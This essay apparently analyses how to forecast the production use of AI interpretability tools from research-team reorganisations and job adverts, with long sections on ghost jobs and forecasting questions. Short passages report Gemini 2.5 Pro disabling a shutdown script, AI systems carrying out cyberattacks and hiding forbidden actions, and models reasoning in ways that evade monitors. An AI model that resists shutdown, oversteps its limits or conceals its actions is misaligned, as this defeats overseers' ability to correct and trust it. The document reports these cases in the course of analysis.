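The result that most impressed Google DeepMind's researchers was an audit that involved steering a commercial model, but no customer received a steered answer. A forecaster who took "pragmatic" to mean "about to enter products" would have misunderstood what the researchers admired.

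### New tests of progress

The team also changed how it measures success because of its own work on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of 2024, it judged the autoencoders mainly by how accurately they could reconstruct activations from a small number of active units. The scores improved, but nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be before it was useful.

The researchers learned more when they used the method on a practical task. They had expected classifiers built from sparse autoencoder units to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Nanda and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders are good for finding things nobody thought to look for. If researchers already know which concept they want to detect, a simple probe or steering vector usually works better.

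Projects now need a "proxy task", an objective test on a current model that stands in for a problem with future models. For example, one group of researchers secretly trains a goal into a model and another group tries to discover it. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but they aim to review each direction after two weeks and drop it if there is no sign of progress.

Nanda and colleagues warn that people can also optimise too hard for a proxy. A lie detector that flags a model only when it writes "I should lie now" might get an excellent score but miss real deception.

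These tests are clearly better for finding out whether a method works. They are less helpful for predicting deployment, because none of the examples measures what a live service needs, such as a low rate of false alarms among millions of ordinary users. A project can succeed on its proxy task and never reach customers. And if a team tries to abandon unpromising ideas after two weeks, news that it has started work on a new monitor is weak evidence that the monitor will be deployed.

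More practical goals can even lead researchers away from interpretability. The same team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Studying the model's internals would have taken a lot of work, so the researchers first read its written reasoning, which seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. They solved the problem without examining any activations, by changing the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, after which the model always complied.

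Nanda and colleagues say they don't particularly care whether their group keeps the name "Mechanistic Interpretability Team". That is sensible for people who want to reduce risk, but it makes the name a less reliable guide to the team's methods. If such a team moved to a product group next year, an outsider would have to check whether it still worked with activations.

### Did the new goals lead to Gemini's probes?

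Five of the seven people who wrote the January 2026 paper on Gemini's probes, including Kramár and Engels, also signed the announcement. Most of the people whose research informed a production tool had therefore publicly adopted more practical goals. A forecaster who read the announcement on 1 December and predicted that some of the team's work would soon reach customers would have looked right within weeks.

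The overlap in names is weak evidence that the new goals and the probes are connected, because both documents came from one fairly small team and would probably have shared many names anyway. The order of events is also unclear, since the change of direction took place over the year before the announcement and Google may have deployed the probes before December. The new goals may have led to the probes, or early success with probes may have persuaded the team that practical work was worthwhile.

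The announcement also gave careful readers a reason to draw the opposite conclusion. Nanda and colleagues say their approach is not just "applied interpretability", which they define as taking a real task as the objective. Their example of applied interpretability is monitoring systems for near-term misuse, which is what the Gemini probes do. In his talk, Nanda also asked whether the team now did applied work and answered "No".

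Both can be true, because Google DeepMind had recruited separately for an Applied Interpretability subteam to work on such probes, and researchers can contribute to a live tool while spending most of their time on other work. But the recruitment post for one job on that subteam was a much better early sign of the probes than the team's long statement of its philosophy.

The timescale is another reason for caution. Nanda and colleagues want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they particularly value results in the next two to five years because AGI might arrive early. Although these timescales are short for basic science, they are very long for forecasting next year's products.

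There is no sign that the researchers' reporting line changed. Interpretability was part of Google DeepMind's group for long-term AI safety in 2024, and Shah and Farquhar still described interpretability researchers as part of their safety team in July 2026. The fifteen people credited with putting the probes into Gemini belonged to a separate workstream. So Google got interpretability into production by having researchers develop the method and other staff install it. An outsider waiting for researchers to be transferred would have missed this.

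Some readers thought the change had a drawback. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Nanda and colleagues concede that this might be true, and report some disagreement within the team, but think that too many researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work. If the critics are right, practical goals might speed up the deployment of existing methods but leave fewer new ones to deploy in ten years.

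Another commenter, a longstanding sceptic of the field, thanked Nanda for writing the post and added, "Most people pivot quietly." This complicates comparisons between teams that changed their goals and teams that didn't, because some that appear not to have changed will have done so without telling anyone.

### Anthropic's priorities update

Anthropic's interpretability team also initially aimed to break a model down into understandable parts and explain how they work together. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. The team now does more research that it expects to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has also started to study what Lindsey calls model cognition at different levels of abstraction, which need not involve tracing every mechanism.

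Part of the reason is that black-box monitoring, the usual approach, may stop working so well. It relies on a model's answers and written reasoning, so it may miss a dangerous plan if the model can solve a hard problem without writing down its reasoning. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model was much better at unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that "improving, evaluating, and deploying" white-box monitoring, which inspects a model's activations, has become more urgent.

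This is a better reason to expect deployment than a general wish to be useful, because the need should grow as models improve. It also goes beyond the use Anthropic disclosed in early 2026, when it described probes that are used to look for customers who misuse Claude, for example to plan a cyberattack. Lindsey is more concerned with misbehaviour by the model itself, including when its written reasoning shows no sign of it.

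Although the update came about 300 days after the Opus 4.6 probes, it could still be an early sign of a different kind of monitoring. Anthropic has already built the infrastructure for reading activations on live traffic, which should make another probe easier to add. A forecaster could predict that by June 2028, 18 months after the update, the company will disclose a probe that checks customers' conversations for misbehaviour by Claude itself.

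That prediction might easily fail even if Lindsey's team does everything it intends to. The team wants to catch misaligned behaviour "in training and deployment", but much of the monitoring could be of training runs or agents used by Anthropic's own staff, neither of which counts as production use. The 6 to 18 months is also the time until the research helps with safety work, and helping with an audit could count as that.

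Lindsey's second reason is that Anthropic needs to find out what caused certain incidents and explain them to the public. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. The interpretability team has put a lot of effort into investigating and explaining such incidents. Reconstructing the cause of a past incident is valuable, but it doesn't involve monitoring live traffic. If most of the team's practical work is of this kind, its new priorities will lead to better incident reports but not necessarily to more probes.

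The change in goals is also incomplete. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published as recently as August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) start from the old hope of reading a neural network like a computer program. They train a single-layer model and study which of its internal connections matter to its behaviour and which are harmful or irrelevant by-products. This work is very far from customers. A published list of priorities is also not unusual enough to be a strong signal for forecasters, since the team had already issued one in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024).

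Anthropic still listed Interpretability as a separate research team in July 2026, alongside teams such as Alignment and Societal Impacts. Lindsey still wrote on behalf of the interpretability team in December. A team can keep its name and get a new manager, so this doesn't rule out a change in reporting lines, but the public evidence shows new work rather than a transfer.

### Staff who did move

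Three days before Lindsey's update, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a much larger change in staffing. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

The first group came mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, which build and run Claude. They were moving from model development towards safety, whereas people usually worry or hope that researchers will move the other way. Moves in this direction may be just as informative to a forecaster. Inference engineers already know the kind of optimised code that makes activations hard to reach in a live service, so ten of them on a monitoring project might do more to get a new probe running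 than ten more interpretability researchers.

Anthropic has not published how many of these people work on monitoring, or whether their monitors use activations. Many may work on security. In the same announcement, Amodei described more than 18,000 security problems the company had found and fixed, and new computing clusters meant to make it harder to steal a model. The move is therefore moderate evidence of more safety engineering at Anthropic, but only slight evidence of more interpretability in production.

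The employees may also have changed teams only temporarily. Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, so some of them may have been free for a couple of months and may go back when training starts. If the inference engineers are still working on monitoring in the spring of 2027, the case for a lasting commitment will be much stronger.

OpenAI is an example of a loan, although the interpretability researchers come from another company. On 16 November 2026, it signed agreements with four outside organisations that will assess its models. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Goodfire, will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models.

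The agreement is a poor basis for forecasting production use because it covers an earlier stage. OpenAI wrote that the first assessments would focus on models "during training and internal use", and Goodfire's main task includes monitoring and debugging training runs. thezvi also complains that the evaluators will not get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Limited access would make it hard for them to install anything in a live service. The loan might still lead to production use if OpenAI liked Goodfire's tools enough to keep using them and later applied them to customers' conversations.

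No confirmed transfer of OpenAI's interpretability researchers to a product group is known. But if they already worked in Safety Systems, as the label on the June 2025 advert suggests, they could have helped with OpenAI's activation classifiers without a reorganisation that outsiders would notice.

### Google's reorganisation in 2026

Google changed the leadership of its AI work in August 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026), Demis Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took over and now reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to start a company.

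Kavukcuoglu was also leading the development of Gemini 4. His promotion put every researcher at Google DeepMind under the person in charge of its main product. This moved interpretability researchers closer to Gemini on the organisation chart, but it did the same for people working on fusion or genomics, so it shouldn't be treated as a decision about interpretability.

A second change moved staff out of research but no closer to a product. By September 2026, Google was transferring its 90-person AI responsibility team from Google DeepMind to global affairs, which works on public policy. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the team will lose access and independence and become worse at detecting threats.

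If those fears are justified, the move would reduce the team's influence over what Google deploys. Yet a simple count of safety staff leaving research would include 90 departures, which might be mistaken for a sign that safety work was entering products. A responsibility team isn't an interpretability team, so its move has no direct bearing on Gemini's probes, but it does show why where staff go matters more than the fact that they left research.

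### The AlphaFold comparison

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, shows what can happen when a company moves a successful research team towards its products. Most of the researchers who wrote the AlphaFold papers moved to other work over about a year, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, which is based on Financial Times reporting. Google DeepMind confirmed the moves.

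Some of the researchers joined projects built around Gemini. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, and his colleague Jonas Adler went to a group that was trying to improve Google's coding models. Google wanted them for their general ability in AI, but an outsider who saw protein researchers joining a Gemini project might have wrongly predicted that Gemini would soon include protein prediction.

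Interpretability researchers also have general skills, such as running experiments on large models and finding out why something went wrong, that a product team could use to fix coding errors or improve training data. A transfer is therefore much stronger evidence of deployment if the researchers move as a group and keep working on the same tools. If they are spread across several projects, the company may be winding the research down.

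Other AlphaFold researchers joined Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that Google's parent, Alphabet, had created in 2021. This is closer to the kind of move that would help forecast production use, because the company needed their knowledge of proteins. But the company had existed for years by then, so their arrival would have been a late sign that the technology was going into commercial use.

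Nearly a quarter of the full-time Google DeepMind staff who wrote the original AlphaFold papers have left the company. A few months after moving to the coding group, Jumper announced that he was going to Anthropic, and Adler is following him. People who joined a company to do science may not want to maintain a product, so a transfer that looks like a step towards deployment could leave the company with fewer people who understand the method. The comparison with interpretability is limited because AlphaFold was a finished and famous system before its team broke up, while interpretability researchers are still trying to establish which of their methods work.

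### Other reasons why teams change

The AlphaFold moves suggest that Google DeepMind was reconsidering research in several fields. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its science programme, told the Financial Times that a strategy based on grand challenges had "evolved". That wider change may explain part of the pressure on the interpretability team to produce practical results. A forecaster can check whether unrelated teams at the same company were changing in the same way at about the same time. If they were, the forecaster should attribute less of the interpretability team's change to interpretability's own prospects.

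The new leadership probably does not explain the pragmatic turn, which came eight months before Kavukcuoglu's promotion. The AlphaFold moves also began before the promotion, since The Decoder was still describing Hassabis as chief executive. New leadership might explain changes at Google DeepMind from August onwards, such as the decision about the responsibility team, but there is no direct evidence for this.

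Cost is a more plausible explanation. Nanda and colleagues stopped giving priority to sparse autoencoders partly because the results didn't justify so much of the field's effort. Saving money would be a reason to use probes, which are cheap to run, but it would be an equally good reason to read a model's written reasoning, as in the shutdown case. Pressure on Alphabet's finances is a weaker explanation, because the interpretability team changed direction long before August 2026, when SiliconANGLE reported that the company's spending on equipment had made its cash flow negative for the first time.

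Departures could also force a reorganisation if a team lost too many people to work on its own. There is no evidence of this at either interpretability team. AlphaFold's best-known researchers changed projects before they left the company.

Incidents seem to have mattered most at Anthropic, where Lindsey named them among the reasons for the interpretability team's new priorities. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay to the next model, but that was a different decision. An incident that makes a company reorganise its researchers will also make it want better monitoring, whether or not those researchers build it, so a forecaster who has already accounted for the incident should raise the forecast only a little when the reorganisation follows. Amodei's announcement and Lindsey's update are also closer to one piece of evidence than two, because they appeared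 three days apart at a company that was moving staff into safety work on a large scale.

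## How much of the hiring signal is noise or branding?

Hiring data can mislead a forecaster through false alarms and missed cases. An advert is a false alarm if the company never fills the job or the new hire's work never reaches customers. A case is missed when a company puts more interpretability into production without advertising, because it finds staff another way or doesn't need any. Studies of the wider labour market suggest that about a fifth of adverts may not lead to a hire, but these studies have serious weaknesses and none covers interpretability jobs. There is little direct evidence that AI companies advertise interpretability jobs for show, and missed cases are probably the bigger problem.

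### How common are ghost jobs?

Ng (2024), in *Why is it so hard to find a job now?*, estimated the share of job adverts that are ghost jobs from 269,347 English-language reviews that applicants wrote about their interviews on Glassdoor. The reviews covered about 1,200 companies. GPT-4o labelled 2,000 of them according to whether they suggested a ghost job, and Ng trained a smaller language model on those labels to classify the rest. It flagged 21 per cent, so Ng concludes that up to 21 per cent of adverts may be ghost jobs.

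That figure depends heavily on the classifier, since a keyword search flagged only 1.6 per cent. Ng prefers the higher figure partly because it is closer to an industry expert's estimate of 50 per cent, but this is a good reason only if the expert was right. Ng also takes the model's flagging of 74.8 per cent of negative reviews as a sign that it works, but a model that mostly detected annoyed applicants would give the same result. Ng acknowledges that some of these applicants may have lost to a better candidate, and that others applied for ghost jobs and never wrote a review, but nobody checked whether the companies had filled the jobs.

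Ng's definition of ghost jobs includes adverts that build a pipeline of candidates, even if the employer wants to fill the job eventually. By this definition, ghost jobs were more common in highly skilled work, and most common at companies with 1,001 to 5,000 employees. Anthropic has recently grown through that range, from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. If Ng is right, Anthropic's interpretability adverts may be more likely than average to be pipeline adverts.

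Greenhouse, whose software Anthropic uses to publish its vacancies, has a similar estimate from employers' records. Quartz reports that Greenhouse found no hiring activity for 18 to 22 per cent of jobs posted online. This is better evidence than applicants' complaints, but a lack of hiring activity doesn't show whether the employer intended to hire. SHRM, an association for human resources staff, describes the figure as the share of jobs with no hiring activity in a given quarter. On that measure, a job posted in the last week of March could count as a ghost job and still go to someone in April.

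*Ghost Jobs* (2023), by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, matched American job adverts to new positions that started within six months at the same company, in the same role, seniority level and state. The number of hires per advert fell from 0.75 in 2018 to below 0.5 in 2023. Revelio concludes that fewer than half of adverts lead to a hire, but one advert can produce several hires, so the ratio doesn't give the share of adverts that succeed. Reposting also lowers the ratio, because an employer that posts a job three times before finding somebody has three adverts and one hire. A specialist who starts after seven months isn't counted.

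For a forecaster, the fall in the ratio of hires to adverts matters more than its level. If a constant fifth of adverts were ghost jobs, twice as many adverts would still mean twice as many real jobs. But if the ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.5, making 75 hires takes 150 adverts instead of 100. Advertising could therefore have grown by half in five years without any growth in hiring.

### Why the "one in three" figure fails

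A more popular figure is that nearly a third of American job adverts lead to no hire. HR Dive, a trade publication, took it from a report by the careers website MyPerfectResume. Employers had 7.4 million openings in June and made 5.2 million hires. MyPerfectResume treated the difference, 30 per cent of the openings, as jobs that never materialised.

The trouble is that the official survey counts openings on one day at the end of the month, but hires over the whole month. Suppose employers fill every job, hire *H* people a month and take an average of *D* months to fill each post. The number of openings on any one day is then

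openings = *H* × *D*

With 5.2 million hires a month, employers who took an average of 43 days to fill each post would have 7.4 million openings at any one time, even with no ghost jobs.

| Average time to fill a job | Openings on one day | Apparent share of ghost jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 2.6 million | Below zero, as hires exceed openings |
| One month | 5.2 million | 0% |
| 43 days | 7.4 million | 30% |
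| Three months | 15.6 million | 67% |

Comparing hires with openings mostly measures how slowly employers hire. In construction, where employers probably hire fast, hires match or even exceed openings, yet Greenhouse's records show that construction has the highest rate of ghost jobs, at 38 per cent. Recruiting interpretability specialists is presumably slow, so this method would make their jobs look especially fake.

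The formula still gives a rough check on Anthropic. Its workforce grew by about 4,360 people in 21 months, or 208 a month, and a job board showed 408 open Anthropic posts in July 2026. If each post led to one hire, Anthropic would need about two months to fill a post, which is plausible for skilled staff. So there is no obvious surplus of adverts over hires. The check can't rule out ghost jobs, because half the posts could be fake if Anthropic filled the other half in about a month. It also leaves out replacements for people who left, though Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*, a Vietnamese newspaper report that draws on CNN, quotes an analyst who says very few people leave.

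### Unfilled, evergreen and duplicate adverts

Some unfilled jobs were real openings rather than ghost jobs. Recruiters told SHRM that managers sometimes pause hiring but leave the advert up, and that companies cancel jobs they had meant to fill. Hung Lee, who edits a recruitment newsletter, suspects that outdated adverts are one of the main causes of the problem, because many stay up for a fixed period unless somebody deletes them. Some companies have already chosen an internal candidate but advertise because their policy requires it.

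These cases affect a forecast differently. If a company cancels an opening for an engineer to run probes, it may have dropped or delayed the project. If it has hired the engineer and forgotten to delete the advert, the project is further along than it looks. An advert for a job that already has an internal candidate still reflects real work, but it appears after the company has decided who will do it.

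An evergreen advert is one that an employer keeps open indefinitely to collect applicants for several openings or future ones. Ng would count many of these as ghost jobs, whereas Lee considers them real opportunities. Anthropic's advert for a safeguards engineer was open for at least 326 days. Anthropic may have struggled to fill one post, hired several people through the advert, or kept collecting applicants for later. It rewrote the duties during that time, so it had not forgotten the advert. The advert is evidence of continuing demand or an attempt to build a pipeline, but not of when Anthropic decided to do anything. A forecaster should count it once rather than once for each month it stays open.

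Anyone who looks at a careers page on a single day will see a disproportionate number of adverts that stay open for a long time. If a company posts twelve adverts a year at random times, and keeps six open for one month and six for eleven, then on an average day 0.5 of the short-lived adverts and 5.5 of the long-lived ones are open. Long-lived adverts are half of those posted but eleven-twelfths of those the visitor sees.

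Duplicates also inflate vacancy counts. Lee says recruitment agencies may advertise a job that the employer is already advertising, and venture capital firms copied Anthropic's safeguards vacancy onto their job boards. Counting vacancies by the employer's reference number removes most of these copies.

Immigration rules also produce misleading adverts. An American employer that sponsors a foreign worker for permanent residence usually has to advertise the job first, to check whether a qualified American worker is available. The foreign worker is often already doing the job, so the advert is not evidence of new work. No interpretability advert from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI is known to be one of these. But AI companies recruit internationally, so a forecaster should be suspicious of an advert that has oddly specific requirements and appears in a newspaper but not on the company's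 careers page.

### Do companies advertise for show?

A company might advertise interpretability jobs to attract researchers, to reassure customers or to look responsible before selling shares. All three motives are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

The case for branding is strongest in recruitment. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that AI companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. This is an outsider's opinion, but Anthropic's standard advert text presents interpretability to every applicant, including those for sales jobs. That is direct evidence that Anthropic uses interpretability to describe itself to recruits, but not that its interpretability jobs are fake.

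Anthropic may write its job adverts partly to appeal to customers. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Amodei told Fortune businesses want models that are easily controlled and understood. He was not talking about job adverts, so the link to them is only an inference. If he is right, Anthropic also has a commercial reason to put interpretability into its products, so an advert written partly to appeal to customers could be a better sign of deployment than one written to appeal to researchers.

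The timing gives the share-sale theory limited support. On 3 December 2025, Semafor relayed a report that Anthropic had hired a law firm to begin work on a possible listing. Anthropic added "Interpretability or probes" to its safeguards advert between January and March 2026. The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, mentions its "commitment to artificial intelligence ("AI") safety and responsibility".

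However, Anthropic was advertising for interpretability engineers by April 2024, twenty months before Semafor's article. The phrase about probes was also one of six optional kinds of experience, which is an odd place for a message to investors. The S-1 filing would have been a much better place to boast about safety, but according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company mentions existential risk only briefly there and wants to sound "as much as possible like a normal company".

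The closest to direct criticism is of a study of Anthropic's workforce, not its adverts. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, reported that the company was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff as its use of AI agents grew. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), a second-hand account of a Guardian article, outside researchers questioned the study's framing and the motives behind it, at a time when Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market within weeks. Their suspicion is unproven but reasonable, because Anthropic sells the agents whose effects the study describes.

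An internal message or a recruiter's admission that the company posted jobs for its reputation would be stronger evidence, but none is publicly known. A forecaster could instead test the theory that the share sale prompted the adverts. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to Tiền Phong. If the theory is right, the proportion of Anthropic's vacancies that are in interpretability should fall during 2027. Google would be a useful comparison because its parent company has been listed for years, unlike OpenAI, which is planning a share sale too.

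### Is a costly hire a real commitment?

One reply is that a company's motive for creating a job doesn't matter if it hires someone. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports that Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on staff in its latest quarter. With 5,300 employees, that is about $322,000 each for the quarter, nearly two-thirds of it in shares. A company that pays this much for an interpretability engineer will presumably want the engineer to do interpretability work, even if it created the job to impress people.

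This is a good reply to the claim that the jobs are purely for show, but the company pays that money only when it hires someone, and an advert costs almost nothing. Ng cites a manufacturer who needed one employee and paid a recruitment site $400 a month for three listings, so posting the other two jobs cost her nothing extra.

Even hiring a few researchers for the sake of its reputation would be cheap for Anthropic. Ten average employees cost about $3.2 million a quarter, or about 0.02 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, which thezvi puts at $16.8 billion. The main sacrifice is probably the time of specialists and managers, who could have been doing other work.

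A hire also commits the company only to research, which it may never deploy. A safeguard that drives customers away is a more convincing signal. In a reply to a critic, reproduced by thezvi, Amodei listed safety decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially. One was to block biological misuse with classifiers so strict that biologists joke about them and competitors point to them to sell their own products. thezvi agrees that the decisions were costly, but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

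The motive is disputed here too, but something is running on the live service. Complaints from blocked customers are better evidence of a working safeguard than an advert for someone to build one, though they don't show whether the safeguard reads activations.

### Hiring that leaves no advert

Companies can staff interpretability projects in several ways that don't appear on a careers page. Internal transfers are the clearest example. When Anthropic decided in late 2026 to move more than 100 technical employees into safety work, it didn't need to advertise their new jobs.

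A manager may hire a referred candidate before posting the job, or tell the candidate to apply through an evergreen advert that has been up for months. Either way, the number of adverts stays the same. A company can also take on researchers for a few months through a fellowship and offer permanent jobs to the best of them. Outsiders then see one call for applications, probably covering many areas of safety research, and no advert for the permanent jobs.

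When a company contracts out interpretability work, the hiring for that work appears at the contractor. If OpenAI relied more on Goodfire's interpretability researchers, the extra vacancies might be at Goodfire, and a forecaster watching only OpenAI would miss them.

Referrals and fellowships probably matter more in interpretability hiring than in most technical hiring, because the field is small and many managers will already know the candidates. This is an inference, since AI companies do not routinely publish how they recruited their interpretability staff. Names in papers and acknowledgements provide some of this information, but usually only after the work is done.

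Vague terms in adverts, such as "classifiers", hide other interpretability jobs, and this could become more common. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise in a particular area. If their adverts change to match, they will name fewer methods. Fewer adverts could then mention probes even as more of the people hired work on probes.

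### When AI systems do the research

A company might also expand its interpretability work without hiring anyone, because AI systems do more of it. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, AI agents directed by Anthropic's employees worked six times as many hours as the employees did. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* gives the ratio in research as 19 to 1. It also reports that in the study's survey, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

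Some of the agents' work is close to interpretability. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports, citing an amended version of the share-sale filing, that Claude increasingly runs experiments and automates evaluations and safety audits. Suppose a probe for a new harm used to take two engineers three months, and one engineer with agents can now build it in two weeks. The company could then go from one probe to ten without posting a job. This is plausible, since Google's researchers have already used AlphaEvolve to design probes automatically.

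The figures need some caution because an hour of an agent's work is not worth an hour of a researcher's, and somebody has to check what the agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. They also compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not, and found that the adopters' code output rose sharply. But the adopters may have differed from the others in ways that affected their output, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more working safeguards.

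Anthropic's technical hiring was still growing in absolute terms, so agents have not replaced it, but they have probably weakened the link between how many people a company hires and how much work it can do. The effect should be largest for junior jobs, whose share of technical hires fell from 27 to 9 per cent. A lack of adverts for junior probe engineers is therefore weaker evidence against deployment than it would have been in 2024.

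### Can headcount figures help?

If companies published the number of people in each team, forecasters could compare adverts with actual hires. Anthropic's filing might include these numbers, because companies that sell shares to the public have to describe their workforce. thezvi's close reading, IBTimes UK and TechRadar all give a total of about 5,300 employees. None of them gives separate numbers for research, safeguards or product staff, so it is unclear whether the filing does.

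The nearest substitute comes from the workforce study. Financial Express reports that the technical share of Anthropic's staff fell from 61 to 56 per cent over a year because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. If the share was 56 per cent in September 2026, Anthropic had about 3,000 technical employees.

Anthropic's technical headcount is much too broad a category to show what is happening to interpretability. If an interpretability team of 50 people doubled, technical headcount would rise by only 1.7 per cent. The company as a whole was adding about 200 people a month, so the number of interpretability adverts would probably have multiplied even if the work had become no more important to Anthropic. Interpretability's share of all vacancies is therefore a better measure than the number of adverts.

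Matching adverts to hires by hand, as Revelio Labs does by computer, would be more useful. For each interpretability advert, a forecaster could search public profiles for somebody who joined the company within six months in a matching role and place, then check later papers to see what that person worked on. This is practical for a few dozen adverts at three companies. It would identify some of the false alarms and give a rough idea of how long the jobs take to fill. Failing to find anyone would be weak evidence that the company hired nobody, since some employees have vague job titles and others have no public profile.

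## How far should each signal move a forecast?

An advert that lists interpretability as an optional skill should move a forecast only a little, but an advert for someone to run probes on customers' conversations should move it a lot, unless the company often posts such adverts for other reasons. To quantify this, a forecaster needs a question with a definite answer and an estimate of how often the advert appears when no deployment follows. Nobody has measured that frequency, so the percentages in the worked example below are illustrative.

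### Three questions for the end of 2028

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have already disclosed probes on live traffic, so a question about a first live monitor has to name another company. These three questions open on 1 January 2027 and close on 31 December 2028:

- Will Meta disclose that it runs a monitor that reads activations on a model it serves to customers?
- Will Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft or Amazon disclose that it uses steering or circuit-level intervention on a model it serves to customers?
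- Will at least five of those seven companies have disclosed a live monitor or a live intervention of this kind?

Three of the seven already count towards the last question, so it needs two more. If Meta discloses a monitor, it needs only one.

The source used to settle a forecast should be a document from the company itself, such as a system card, technical paper or safety report, or a public statement by a named employee. Job adverts shouldn't count, because the same advert could then be used both to predict the outcome and to settle it.

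The forecasting platform Metaculus asks question writers to use absolute dates, list fallback sources and avoid depending on anyone's choice of words. A company's description would therefore count without the words "activations" or "probe", as long as it makes clear that the tool uses the model's internal computations.

Metaculus also assumes that a question is about the truth, not about what a particular source reports, unless the author stresses otherwise. Here the author has to, because outsiders cannot check what a company runs. Anthropic (2026), in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of public safety goals, explains that it redacts the public version partly to avoid telling attackers about its protections. A company could run a monitor for years without disclosing it, so it helps to estimate use and disclosure separately:

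P(disclosed) = P(used) × P(disclosed, if used)

If there is a 60 per cent chance that Meta will use such a monitor and a 70 per cent chance that it would disclose one, the forecast is 42 per cent.

Vague wording can make a forecasting question hard to resolve. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would regularly sell a dish made from a cultured animal product. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly sell" and "restaurant" meant, and the bet needed an arbiter. For interpretability, most of the ambiguous cases have already come up, so question writers can decide now how to resolve them.

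| Case | Ruling |
|---|---|
| A "classifier" or "probe", with no sign that it reads activations | Doesn't count |
| A shadow deployment that scores customers' live conversations for at least 30 days | Counts as a monitor |
| Steering in a list of possible methods | Doesn't count |
| A short public demonstration, or a tool that lets customers steer a model themselves | Doesn't count |
| Use only in audits, training or work by the company's own staff | Doesn't count |
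| A company that resells another developer's monitored model | Counts for the developer only |
| A vendor's claim about a customer | Doesn't count until the customer confirms it |
| Use before the deadline, disclosed afterwards | Doesn't count |

The ruling on vendors matters because Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast episode from February 2026, credits Goodfire with "landing real enterprise deployments". That phrase is as ambiguous as the word "production" in Goodfire's adverts.

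If somebody finds an earlier document that answers the question about Meta or the one about intervention, that question should be cancelled. For other disputes, *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposes a "resolution council" that decides when no source settles the matter. Three people named before the questions open could do this.

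A company's verdict on its own progress would be a poor basis for settling a forecast. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) includes a plan to use interpretability in its alignment assessments by 1 October 2026, in a way that added something to behavioural tests. On 19 October Anthropic reported that all its recent system cards featured interpretability evidence, but that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended. It then retired the goal instead of marking it completed. Anyone could check whether the system cards contained interpretability evidence, but a question about whether Anthropic would "meet its interpretability goal" would have had no clear answer.

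### Why hiring can't show that preference optimisation has been displaced

An advert for a probe engineer should barely change a forecast of whether probes will displace preference optimisation. A company that trains its model on preferences and then monitors it with a probe needs the same engineer as a company that has abandoned preference optimisation, so the advert is about equally likely in both cases.

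A fall in adverts for preference work wouldn't be conclusive either. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found 27 open human data jobs at xAI and no dedicated jobs for human labellers at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. But they note that other AI companies use human labelling at scale and tend to outsource it or hire less visibly, so a lack of adverts doesn't show that a company has stopped using it.

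To measure displacement, researchers would have to train versions of a model with and without preference optimisation and compare their behaviour. Only the developer can do this for a commercial model, and it might not publish the details. Anthropic has written that it may train on human preference labels without publishing them.

### A worked update

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a signal is if the outcome is coming than if it is not. To use it, a forecaster converts the starting probability into odds and multiplies:

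new odds = old odds × P(signal, if the outcome is coming) / P(signal, if it is not)

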